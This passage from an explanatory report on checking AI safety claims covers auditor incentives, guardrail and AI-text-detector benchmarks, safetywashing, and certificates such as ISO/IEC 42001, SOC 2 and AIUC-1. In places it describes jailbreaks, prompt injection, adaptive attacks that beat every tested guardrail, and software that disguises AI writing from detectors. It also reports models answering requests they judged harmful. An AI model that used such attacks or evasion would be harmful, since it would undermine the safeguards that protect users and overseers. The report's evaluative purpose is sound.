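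Unlike the students, companies can negotiate contracts, call a seller's other customers and hire someone to inspect the work. These protections help most with failures that someone eventually notices.

### Changing who hires and pays the auditor

The strongest evidence on auditors comes from a real market in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with high pollution potential must send the regulator an audit every year and choose and pay the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

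The existing system had strict formal rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. The researchers concluded that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

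The study covered 473 plants and randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, without warning.
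- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also took readings at some plants under the old system, which showed how much auditors there were misreporting. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit, while the engineers found that 59 per cent did. Auditors placed 73 per cent of plants just under the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously low, but the engineers found only 19 per cent there. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of auditors' readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant complied.

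The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the plants where they had been assigned and paid from the central fund, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors put 39 per cent of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the engineers' checks.

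Plants in the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of this gap. Capping their readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14, although the researchers give reasons for thinking those readings were genuine. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

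The share of plants that met the legal limits barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punishes plants. It seldom shuts down those slightly over the limit but often threatens to close those far above it or cuts off their electricity, so honest reports mattered most to the dirtiest plants.

The researchers tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, on strong assumptions about the harm from pollution. They could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they had not randomised its timing. The trial was also short, at two years, and in the long run auditors might start to collude with the engineers who check them. Plants were no more likely to take part under the new system,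 and in a typical year about three in ten in each group submitted no audit.

An AI company that pays for an audit to show customers a certificate wants a favourable result, as the factories did, and an auditor who doesn't give it one may lose the next contract. The Gujarat prices also suggest that buyers can compare the price of an audit with the cost of the tests it claims to include. If the price is lower, the auditor may not have done them.

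The main difference between auditing pollution and auditing AI is measurement. The engineers typically returned about ten days after the auditor and tested the same pollutants at the same place. A second team could check a guardrail in a similar way if the seller kept the version the auditor examined and the auditor recorded every attack. But there is no instrument for measuring the probability that a developer will lose control of its AI systems. A second team could catch fabrication by confirming that the auditor had run the tests it reported. However, both teams could use the same inadequate method and agree on the wrong answer, in which case paying auditors for agreement would reward their shared mistake.

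The experiment also depended on a powerful regulator. Around 10 per cent of the plants that submitted audits had lost their electricity or water at least once in the year before the study. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, which helped to fund the research, adds that the regulator approved the changes under study and had a place on the study team. Changing how AI auditors are paid would require a body that could impose the arrangement on companies and act on the results.

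### Where the three experiments agree and clash

In all three experiments, the improvement came from something sellers could not control. Researchers set the accuracy scores, software enforced liability, and independent engineers repeated the auditors' readings. Safeguards that relied on buyers' own memories or on auditors' fear of losing their certification helped much less.

The experiments also suggest that careful work has to be profitable. Gujarat's auditors charged less than a proper audit cost to carry out, and the students who had to do adequate work under competition earned less than if they had not traded. A buyer who insists on both the lowest price and a demanding guarantee may attract only careless or overconfident sellers.

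The experiments seem to disagree about whether information helps buyers. Accuracy scores helped people choose AI systems, but verifiability did not help the students who bought services. This is probably because the scores were evidence of whether a system worked, while verifiability only let buyers see which job the seller had done. A guardrail's log of blocked requests similarly shows only what the guardrail did. The share of new attacks it stops in an independent test is closer to an accuracy score.

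The evidence on honesty also supports two different approaches. Some student sellers were honest in every round and others cheated in every round, which suggests that buyers should look for trustworthy suppliers. In Gujarat, the same audit firms were more truthful under one system than under the other, which suggests changing the incentives instead. The Gujarat result deserves more weight for AI audits because it comes from professional firms doing their usual work.

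Finally, the experiments differ on whether buyers should be free to choose. Choice helped people who could see accuracy scores, did not make trading in the students' market more honest, and contributed to the problem in Gujarat. The effect depends on what the chooser wants. A bank that hires someone to test a guardrail before buying it has good reason to choose a strict tester, because it wants to find the faults, while a guardrail maker that needs a certificate has a reason to choose a lenient one.

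## Independent tests: whether safety products do what sellers say

A bank that tests a guardrail before buying it needs to measure both the *detection rate*, which is the share of harmful inputs the guardrail flags, and the *false-alarm rate*, which is the share of harmless inputs it flags. Neither is much use alone, since a guardrail that flagged every input would have a detection rate of 100 per cent.

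Many guardrails give each input a score and flag anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless inputs. Sellers can pick whichever threshold suits their advertising, so a fair comparison sets the same false-alarm rate for each product. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), a developer's test of its own guardrail, compares it with a DeepSeek model on harmful requests. The two scored almost the same on F1 (88.8 per cent for the guardrail and 88.5 per cent for DeepSeek), a common measure that combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. But when each could flag no more than 5 per cent of safe requests, the guardrail caught 78.6 per cent of the harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 46.6 per cent.

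### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 per cent of the messages to the bank's chatbot are harmful. The guardrail catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the guardrail flags 95 of those. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The share of its alarms that are correct is:

95 ÷ (95 + 495) = 0.16

About five in six alarms therefore flag an innocent customer. If only one message in a thousand were harmful, just 2 per cent of alarms would be correct.

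Lowering the false-alarm rate is usually more useful than catching more attacks. Cutting it from 5 to 0.5 per cent would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 16 to 66 per cent, while catching every attack would raise that share only to 17 per cent.

The same example shows why a buyer should distrust "accuracy", the share of all verdicts that are right. This guardrail is 95 per cent accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99 per cent accurate.

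### What a perfect score proves

If a product gets through 3,000 trials without a failure, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that its true failure rate is no more than about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − *p*) raised to the power 3,000, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.1 per cent and smaller for any higher *p*. For any large test with no failures, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit.

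Small tests provide much weaker evidence. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that two detectors of AI-written text wrongly flagged none of 200 texts written by people. With a sample of that size, each detector could still wrongly flag up to about 1.5 per cent of such texts (the 95 per cent upper limit, estimated as 3 divided by 200).

The calculation works only if future inputs resemble the tests. This is a reasonable assumption for false alarms, because customers do not try to get blocked and their questions stay similar from month to month. It is a bad assumption for attacks because, as Grigg argued, attackers switch to methods that the tests left out.

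A *fixed* test gives every product the same inputs. An *adaptive* test lets testers change their next attempt after seeing what the product blocks. Fixed tests cost little to run and make products easy to compare. Adaptive tests are closer to a real attack, but their results depend on the testers' skill and patience.

### Guardrails compared

*How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, tests the guardrails built into three cloud platforms on a fixed set of 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 malicious ones. Each malicious prompt had worked against some model before. The company's researchers, who finished the test by March 2025, turned every filter to its strictest setting and ran the same language model on each platform. The last column of this table shows the earlier calculation applied to their results.

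| | Malicious prompts blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input | Share of alarms that would be correct if 1% of prompts were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 of 123 | 1 of 1,000 | 84% |
| Platform 2 | 112 of 123 | 6 of 1,000 | 61% |
| Platform 3 | 114 of 123 | 131 of 1,000 | 7% |

Platform 3 stopped two more attacks than Platform 2 but also blocked 125 more harmless prompts. Most of its false alarms were mathematics questions. Filters on model answers stopped hardly anything on any platform, partly because the model itself often refused to help.

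Palo Alto Networks sells products that protect AI systems, so it gains if customers think the built-in guardrails are inadequate. The study is good evidence that guardrails differ, but buyers can't use it to choose between them because the company withheld the platforms' names.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) does name the products it tested. Its benchmark, BELLS, from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, compared five specialised products with general language models that the researchers simply asked whether a message was harmful. When the messages were undisguised requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, GPT-4 and Nvidia's NeMo caught every one. Lakera Guard caught 63 per cent, LangKit caught 20 per cent, and LLM Guard and Meta's Prompt Guard caught none.

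Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that the specialised products mostly recognised the style of known attacks, and that catching misuse depends on a model's general ability. NeMo fits this explanation because it sent a detailed prompt to a general model, GPT-3.5. But models did not always refuse requests they recognised as harmful. Claude 3.7 answered up to 30 per cent of the requests that, when asked separately, it classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half.

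The comparison was a little unfair to products with narrower purposes. Prompt Guard is designed to detect *jailbreaks*, messages worded to get around a model's safety training, and a blunt request for a weapon contains no such wording. Still, a buyer who saw only the label "AI security" could easily expect it to catch blunt requests too.

The follow-up study ran each specialised product only on the kind of task it was for. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including newer general models such as GPT-5.4. None of the three sells guardrails. Their results partly reverse the earlier conclusion:

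- **Harmful requests.** Qwen3Guard, a specialised model, caught 94.9 per cent and raised no false alarms on 300 harmless requests. The general model gpt-oss-120b did about as well (93.5 and 0.3 per cent) but took nearly four times as long.
- **Jailbreaks.** General models did better. Lakera Guard caught 95.3 per cent of jailbreaks, but it also flagged 81.9 per cent of harmless requests that used similar wording. GPT-5.4 caught 86.4 per cent and flagged 12.5 per cent.
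- **Prompt injection.** Two specialised detectors led. PIGuard caught 92.1 per cent with 0.3 per cent false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2 per cent. The researchers had asked the general models to look for harm, though, and a prompt about injection might have helped them.

Lakera Guard's poor result of 81.9 per cent is little guide to how it handles ordinary traffic. Few bank customers ask about their balance in the style of a jailbreak, and a bank might be willing to block those who do. The figure matters more to a company whose users have good reasons to write unusual prompts, such as security researchers.

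The testers' choice of harmless examples can greatly change a product's measured false-alarm rate. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline requests and found no false alarms in 300 harmless ones, though a sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of up to 1 per cent. *Exstill* (2026), in which another developer tests its own product, reports that on one measure two smaller versions of Qwen3Guard and a third guardrail raised false alarms on between 17.8 and 29.2 per cent of harmless items. The models' size may explain some of the gap, but harder examples probably explain more.

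A test can also favour a product by accident. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French developer Mistral scored 97 per cent, the highest result by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had written some of the test prompts. After the researchers had those prompts reworded, the small model's score fell to 94 per cent and no other score changed much. A seller who generates test attacks with the model behind its own product could inflate its score in the same way without noticing.

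Neither the vendor's study nor the two BELLS studies adjusted prompts to beat the particular guardrail being tested. Waibl and colleagues also did not test long conversations, AI agents or real traffic. The detection rates are best read as measures of how well a guardrail detects familiar attacks.

### Detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text have a longer public record, since schools and publishers started buying them soon after ChatGPT came out. Testers can also establish the right answer more easily, because a text from before 2020 is almost certainly by a person.

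Sellers of AI detectors advertise very high accuracy. In 2023 GPTZero reported 99 per cent accuracy in its own test, with 2 per cent false alarms and no misses. *All About False Positives in AI Detectors*, published by Pangram, puts the false-alarm rate of the company's detector on academic essays at 0.004 per cent, or one in 25,000, and quotes a rate of 0.51 per cent from its competitor Turnitin. At a university that receives 100,000 papers a year, Pangram's rate would lead to 4 false accusations and Turnitin's to about 500.

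Two independent studies tested GPTZero, Pangram and Originality.ai. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) used 1,992 human-written passages in six genres and matching passages by four AI models. It used the thresholds that worked best for each detector on those same passages, so customers should expect slightly worse results. The research group Epoch AI tested versions from June 2026 at their default settings on 495 human-written passages and on AI-written passages, some generated from a simple prompt and some imitating a particular author.

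| | GPTZero | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms advertised | 2% | 0.004% |
| False alarms in Jabarian and Imas, by genre | 0–2.4% | 0–0.8% |
| False alarms in Epoch AI | 0 of 495 | 0 of 495 |
| Misses in Jabarian and Imas, by genre and AI model | 0–7% | 0–2% |
| Misses in Epoch AI, simple prompt | 1% | 0% |
| Misses in Epoch AI, AI imitating an author | 11% | 10% |

The advertised false-alarm rates hold up fairly well. GPTZero's measured rate was about the same as advertised or lower. Pangram's advertised rate may be right, but confirming it would take about 75,000 human texts with no false alarms, far more than either study used. Originality.ai did worse in Epoch AI's test, flagging 19 of the 495 human passages. Sixteen of the 19 were fiction, so an average over all genres understates the risk for novelists.

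In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme. It flagged virtually no essays from the three years before applicants could have used ChatGPT, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often. Earlier detectors had a much worse reputation for such bias. Bloomberg's *Do AI Detectors Work?* reported a finding that they flagged more than half of essays by non-native English students.

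Sellers' claims about how rarely their detectors miss AI text are less reliable, because people who want to pass off such text as their own can adapt. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues had an AI model write or rewrite abstracts for 642 academic papers. Pangram missed 14 to 19 per cent of these and GPTZero 38 to 44 per cent. After the researchers ran the texts through commercial software for disguising AI writing, both detectors missed over 96 per cent. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram performed well against a different program of this kind. Buyers therefore cannot assume that a detector that works against one such program will work against another.

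Karr and colleagues also contrast the sellers' claims of under 1 per cent false alarms with the 9 to 15 per cent of recent abstracts that the detectors flagged. This comparison is misleading, because the papers' authors may have used AI. Neither detector raised a false alarm on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The researchers are more convincing when they warn that detectors often flag a person's work after AI has polished it. A university that allows such polishing would be accusing an innocent student if it acted on the flag, even though AI may have chosen the words.

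Sellers can still disagree after an independent test. Jabarian and Imas ranked Pangram first, but GPTZero says they read its score from the wrong field in its output. GPTZero reran the benchmark and ranked itself first. Jabarian and Imas provide their code and logs, so someone with no stake in the result could check who is right. Nobody can make such a check when a seller keeps its product from testers, as Turnitin did when Bloomberg asked to try its detector.

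### Schulhoff's charge and the sellers' reply

Sander Schulhoff ran HackAPrompt, a competition that collected more than 600,000 attacks on language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he argues that most of the industry sells automated red teaming and guardrails, which add little protection. He says automated red teaming always finds successful attacks because every current language model is vulnerable, and the same company then offers a guardrail as the fix.

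Sellers usually test guardrails on fixed sets of attacks that people designed for other targets. Schulhoff and researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic instead used both people and software to adapt attacks to guardrails and other defences. They got through every defence they tested, far more often than the defences' developers had reported. Schulhoff adds that guardrails did not discourage people in live contests, even when the guardrails took longer to beat.

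Schulhoff also points out that nobody could test a claim to stop 99 per cent of attacks against every possible prompt, because there are too many. This argument is weaker, since a random sample of a few thousand prompts would be enough if attackers also chose theirs at random, but they do not.

Sellers reply that imperfect protection still lowers risk. Palo Alto Networks calls guardrails "an essential layer of defense", one of several. In its test, the model itself often refused malicious prompts that a filter had let through. In an IBM article, the security specialist Crume accepts that "we're fighting a losing battle and always will be" but thinks the battle is worth fighting.

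Who is right depends largely on how many tries an attacker gets. Suppose a guardrail stops 95 per cent of attempts, and each attempt is independent. Someone who tries once has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, but someone who tries 60 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting through at least once. If the bank locks an account after three alarms, the second attacker's chance falls to 14 per cent, provided opening another account is difficult. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their odds are better. Even so, the guardrail protects a bank far more if the bank acts on alarms instead of only logging them.

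A second filter helps only if it catches attacks that the first one misses. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of attacks would together miss 1 per cent if their errors were unrelated, but 10 per cent if they missed the same attacks.

Schulhoff's contests to break guardrails probably exaggerate the danger to an ordinary company, because their entrants are unusually skilled and persistent. Schulhoff also sells courses and red-teaming services, and has corrected the essay's account of one defence. But the sellers' case has a bigger gap, because neither Palo Alto Networks nor Crume offers figures on whether companies with guardrails suffer fewer incidents than similar companies without them, which is what a buyer most wants to know.

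Both sides could agree on much of what a bank should do. Schulhoff recommends limiting what an AI system can do, and considers monitoring and compliance tools useful. If the bank's chatbot can open only the account of the customer who has logged in, nobody can get it to reveal another customer's details, even if the attack goes undetected. Such limits are harder to set for an agent that must both read and send emails, and Schulhoff expects prompt injection to do real damage with agents of this kind.

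### Safetywashing

Developers also present their models as safer than before, often by quoting scores on safety benchmarks. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether such scores measure anything beyond a model's capability. They use the term to mean presenting capability improvements as safety improvements.

They first gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the model's position on a single factor that explained about 71 per cent of the differences between models on those tests. They then checked whether safety benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 100 per cent would mean an identical order, zero would mean no relation, and a negative figure would mean that more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

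| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −67% |

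For comparison, the capability tests correlated with each other at 67.5 per cent on average. ETHICS and TruthfulQA correlated more strongly with general capability than many capability tests did with one another. A developer could raise its score on either benchmark just by training a larger model.

The scores can still be useful to a bank, because a chatbot that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for customers, whatever the reason. But a high correlation undermines the claim that a developer's safety work produced the improvement, or that the score provides any information about risks that grow with capability. A low correlation does not guarantee that a test is sound, since a badly designed test could also have one.

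A safety benchmark's correlation with capability can depend as much on its scoring formula as on its subject. Ren and colleagues compared two standard measures of *calibration*, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On the same questions, one measure had a 95.5 per cent correlation with the models' accuracy and the other 20.1 per cent. They recommended that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with capability.

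Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) extended the work to AI agents in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, running four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The three benchmarks that most models completed ranked the same 18 models quite differently. One small Llama model was the best of the 18 at not carrying out harmful tasks and the worst at recognising harmless records as harmless. The benchmarks test different behaviours, so these differences do not make any of them wrong, but a developer that can choose which one to quote will usually find one that makes its model look good.

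They also found that a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would score 0.69 on the main measure of the R-Judge benchmark, F1, which gives no direct credit for correctly labeling harmless cases as safe. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent.

Capability and safety now appear less closely linked than the word "safetywashing" might suggest. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that capability and safety are only partly correlated and that training aimed at safety helps more than general progress alone. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) found that newer models broke the rules less often than older ones in only five of nine product families. Among the general models in BELLS-O, newer or larger versions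 mostly raised fewer false alarms but rarely caught more attacks. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to repeat its safety tests, even if the new version is better at other tasks.

### What to ask a seller

Non-expert buyers can ask for most of the evidence that shows whether a product has been tested.

- **What are the detection and false-alarm rates at the same setting?** The buyer should first decide how many false alarms it can tolerate and then compare how much each product catches within that limit. Jabarian and Imas used limits as strict as 0.5 per cent.
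- **How many harmless inputs did the test include, and were they like ours?** Dividing 3 by the number of inputs gives the highest plausible rate after a perfect result. The bank can run this test itself: 3,000 genuine customer questions with no false alarm would limit the rate to about 0.1 per cent.
- **Who wrote the attacks, and did the product's developers see them beforehand?** A seller's result on its own test is best treated as an upper limit, which is how *Gate AI* (2026), one seller's comparison of guardrails, labels such results.
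- **What happened when skilled people tried to beat this product?** The answer should say how many testers took part, how long they had and how often they succeeded. "Nobody got through" means little if two employees tried for an afternoon.
- **How does it compare with something simple?** Useful comparisons are a general model that the tester asks whether each message is harmful, and a filter that flags everything. A specialised product should beat both, or be much faster or cheaper.
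- **Which version and settings did the testers use?** GPTZero complains, with some justice, that published comparisons often leave this out. The buyer also needs to know whether the seller repeats the tests after each update.
- **May we test it ourselves and publish the results?** A refusal leaves the buyer relying on the seller's word.

A buyer who does not know the right answers can still run two products on the same material and compare the results. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled as AI-written, and the two products disagreed on 118. When two products disagree on a yes-or-no question, one of them is wrong, so a person can check those cases first. Agreement does not prove that either is right, because both may make the same mistake.

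Regulators have acted against inflated accuracy claims, but a buyer that wants its money back still needs the seller's figures written into its contract. A buyer can skip some of these questions if a product has a certificate based on testing, but only if the certifier publishes the answers.

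## Certificates and professional credentials: what they check and how they have failed

Most of the certificates that AI companies display cover how the company operates, so a guardrail maker can hold several valid ones even if no outsider has ever tested its product by attacking it.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the chain behind it

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a standard for a *management system*, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of its work. To meet it, a company must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company must state in writing which it applies and why it leaves out the rest.

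The company also decides how much risk is acceptable. Two guardrail makers could therefore hold the same certificate even if one's product misses 5 per cent of known attacks and the other's misses 40 per cent. A bank can infer from the certificate that each seller has someone in charge of handling failures, but not how often failures happen.

The certifier first reviews the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow the procedures. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller check each year. The company pays for all of these reviews. Each certificate has a stated scope, which can be as narrow as one office or product line, so the bank needs to check that it covers the guardrail.

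ISO and IEC write the standard but don't certify companies against it. Certifiers do that, and accreditors such as UKAS assess the certifiers. Since July 2025 a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, has set out what certifiers of AI management systems must do, including what their auditors need to know. It adds to general rules under which a certifier that has advised a company on its management system must wait two years before certifying that company.

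UKAS checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial, and the certifier checks whether the company manages its AI work properly. Neither tests the guardrail. Each is paid by the organisation it checks.

A certifier can also sell ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any accreditation. According to the UK government, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for this standard in September 2025. A British company certified before then may therefore have used a certifier that no national body had checked for this work. Buyers can look up accredited certifiers through CertCheck, a UKAS search service.

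### SOC 2 reports

American customers more often ask a supplier for a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, and the supplier chooses which of the others to add. Only licensed accounting firms may issue these reports.

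A SOC 2 report is an auditor's opinion with supporting detail, although companies often call it a certification. It contains the auditor's conclusion, a signed statement by the company's managers, a description of its systems, and a list of its security controls with the auditor's tests and results. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. For example, a Type I auditor might confirm that the company has a rule for closing the accounts of departing staff, while a Type II auditor would also check whether the accounts of a sample of former staff were closed.

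The company writes the description and usually picks the controls, so a clean report means the company did what it said it does. For the bank, this is good evidence about whether the guardrail's seller will look after the customer messages that pass through its servers, but it doesn't show how many attacks the guardrail stops.

A SOC 2 report is more informative than a pass-or-fail mark because it lists each test and any exceptions the auditor found, but many recipients do not open it.

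### Who checks the accountants

Accounting firms that issue SOC 2 reports must undergo peer review, in which another accounting firm examines a sample of their work and their quality control system. These reviews take place every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Firms receive a rating of pass, pass with deficiencies, or fail.

For Rubbinaccio (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, the compliance software company Secureframe collected AICPA's public records on 24,041 accounting firms and identified 261 that perform SOC 2 work:

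| Peer-review record in March 2026 | SOC 2 firms |
|---|---|
| Passed, with a public rating | 193 |
| Completed a review, but the rating is not public | 31 |
| Last review accepted more than three years ago | 17 |
| Never reviewed | 9 |
| Passed with deficiencies | 7 |
| Failed | 4 |

Secureframe recommends auditors to its customers, so it benefits when people worry about auditors it doesn't recommend, but anyone can search the same records. The records are mostly reassuring. Of the 204 SOC 2 firms in the table with a recent public rating, 95 per cent passed cleanly, compared with 85 per cent of all accounting firms with public ratings.

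Rubbinaccio is too harsh in accusing the 31 firms without a public rating of hiding it, since the same article explains that ratings are confidential by default. They become public if a firm joins one of AICPA's quality centres, performs certain government audits or opts in. Across all accounting firms, 59 per cent of those that had completed a review had no public rating. In theory, firms with good ratings would all publish them. The most likely reason they do not is that few customers look.

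Those who do look may find old information. The committee that oversees peer review in New York State complains that results appear late in AICPA's system and are sometimes inaccurate (New York State Education Department, 2026), so some of the 17 firms whose reviews look old may have newer ones. The committee also referred significantly more cases to the state's disciplinary office in 2025. These referrals give peer review more force than a voluntary scheme would have.

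### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the bank's question because testers attack the AI agent itself, trying to make it leak data, produce harmful answers or take actions it shouldn't. An auditor also reviews the company's policies and controls, much as in a SOC 2 examination. The requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society.

The quarterly retests matter because a company can change the model or instructions behind an agent at any time. If a fault appears on a random day, the next quarterly test is about six weeks away on average, compared with six months for an annual test. More frequent testing helps only if the test can detect the fault and the company cannot prepare a special version for the testers.

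Accounting firms now offer AIUC-1 together with SOC 2 examinations. This saves work because an auditor can use the same evidence about passwords and staff access for both. Customers should still read the two results separately, because a clean SOC 2 report does not make up for a weak result in the agent tests.

AIUC, which sells insurance alongside the certificate, writes the standard and accredits the auditors. This lets it update its tests quickly when new attacks appear, but an auditor that thinks the tests are too easy has no independent accreditor to report this to. The standard is too new for anyone to know whether certified agents fail less often than uncertified ones.

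| | ISO/IEC 42001 | SOC 2 | AIUC-1 | Personal credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone examines | How a company manages its AI work | Controls over systems and data | Controls, plus the behaviour of an AI agent | A person's knowledge |
| Who does it | A certifier, with or without accreditation | A licensed accounting firm | An auditor that AIUC has accredited | A professional body |
| How often | Yearly checks, renewal every three years | Usually every year | Yearly audit, quarterly tests | One exam, then continuing education |
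| Who pays | The company | The company | The company | The candidate or employer |

### Credentials for people

Individuals can also earn qualifications in AI assurance. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) offers the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional certificate. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security managers, offers Advanced in AI Audit and Advanced in AI Security Management. Anyone may sit the IAPP's exam, whereas ISACA requires candidates to already hold an established qualification in auditing or security.

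These are multiple-choice exams that test whether a person knows what prompt injection is and which laws apply to a hiring tool, but not whether the person could get past a bank's guardrail. ISACA's entry requirement is some evidence of practical experience, though mostly with ordinary IT systems.

The UK government thinks the IAPP's certificate may teach some of the skills an AI auditor needs, but it found no clear route into the profession. Its research with the Alan Turing Institute also suggests that a single exam would not suit all auditors. Those who audit a company's governance need leadership and a grasp of strategy, while those who test models need much deeper technical knowledge. All of them must be able to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its compliance with technical requirements.

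*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), from a joint project of the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, reports interviews with 15 people who audit or evaluate AI systems, write standards or train others. The interviewees broadly agreed that assurance is meant to check claims about performance and risk, and that practitioners need technical, legal and risk-management knowledge. They disagreed about how much of each practitioners need and who should issue the credentials.

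They also disagreed about standards. Some wanted a shared standard because it would make clear what an auditor has to cover. Others had found that standards narrowed the work, presumably because customers pay only for what the standard requires.

Groves and colleagues recommend credentials with separate tracks, so that people who audit banks and people who audit social media can prove different skills. They warn that certifying people is "not a silver bullet", and some interviewees doubted that it would make auditors' methods consistent enough to raise standards. Fifteen interviews cannot show whether certified auditors do better work. But the interviewees' doubts deserve attention, because people who earn their living from assurance have good reason to praise credentials.

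### Why the UK chose people before firms

The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of assurance, and left the certification of AI products themselves outside the exercise.

It could certify or register practitioners, certify methods such as a firm's procedure for a bias audit, or accredit assurance firms. Certifying a practitioner here means that a person studies a subject and proves they have learned it, while registration means that an authority compares the person's existing skills and experience with a professional standard.

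The government chose to certify people first, mainly because it thinks the market is too young for the alternatives. Few firms have adopted the technical standards for testing AI, and many assurance jobs combine several methods to suit one customer. Certifying a method could suggest that experts agree it is the right one when they do not. It could also discourage a firm from switching to a better method, because the firm would lose its certificate or have to reapply.

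Cost was another objection. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms in a 2021 survey had opted out because of the expense. Small assurance firms would face the same problem. Accreditation is also difficult because there are too few standards for accreditors to check firms against.

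These arguments are sound, but most of them also apply to certifying professionals, because an examiner has to know what good practice is too. The government concedes that setting up a regulated professional body now could be premature, and has asked a consortium to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a list of required skills and a guide to what information auditors need from customers. Certification or registration would come later, perhaps for AI auditors first because auditing is more mature than other kinds of assurance.

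A profession would make it easier for buyers to find competent people, but it may do less to keep those people honest. Gujarat's pollution auditors were qualified and certified, yet many of their reports were false.

### Trust seals that attracted the wrong websites

A certificate can be worse than useless if bad sellers are more eager to get it than good ones. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Benjamin Edelman, 2009) found this among early online shops and services.

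In the 2000s many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy policies for a fee. Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of certified sites with data from SiteAdvisor, which tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor downloaded programs from each site to check them for spyware or unwanted advertising. It also entered a new email address in each site's forms and counted the junk mail that arrived.

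Among popular websites, 5.4 per cent of those with the TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. Visitors were therefore wrong to take the seal as a good sign, though they had no reason to avoid certified sites, since almost 95 per cent of them were fine.

Part of the gap could have come from which site operators apply for certification. An operator whose site takes orders and collects addresses has more chances to misbehave, and more reason to want a privacy seal, than one whose site only displays text. Edelman therefore repeated the comparison among complex commercial sites only, and the certified sites were still significantly worse.

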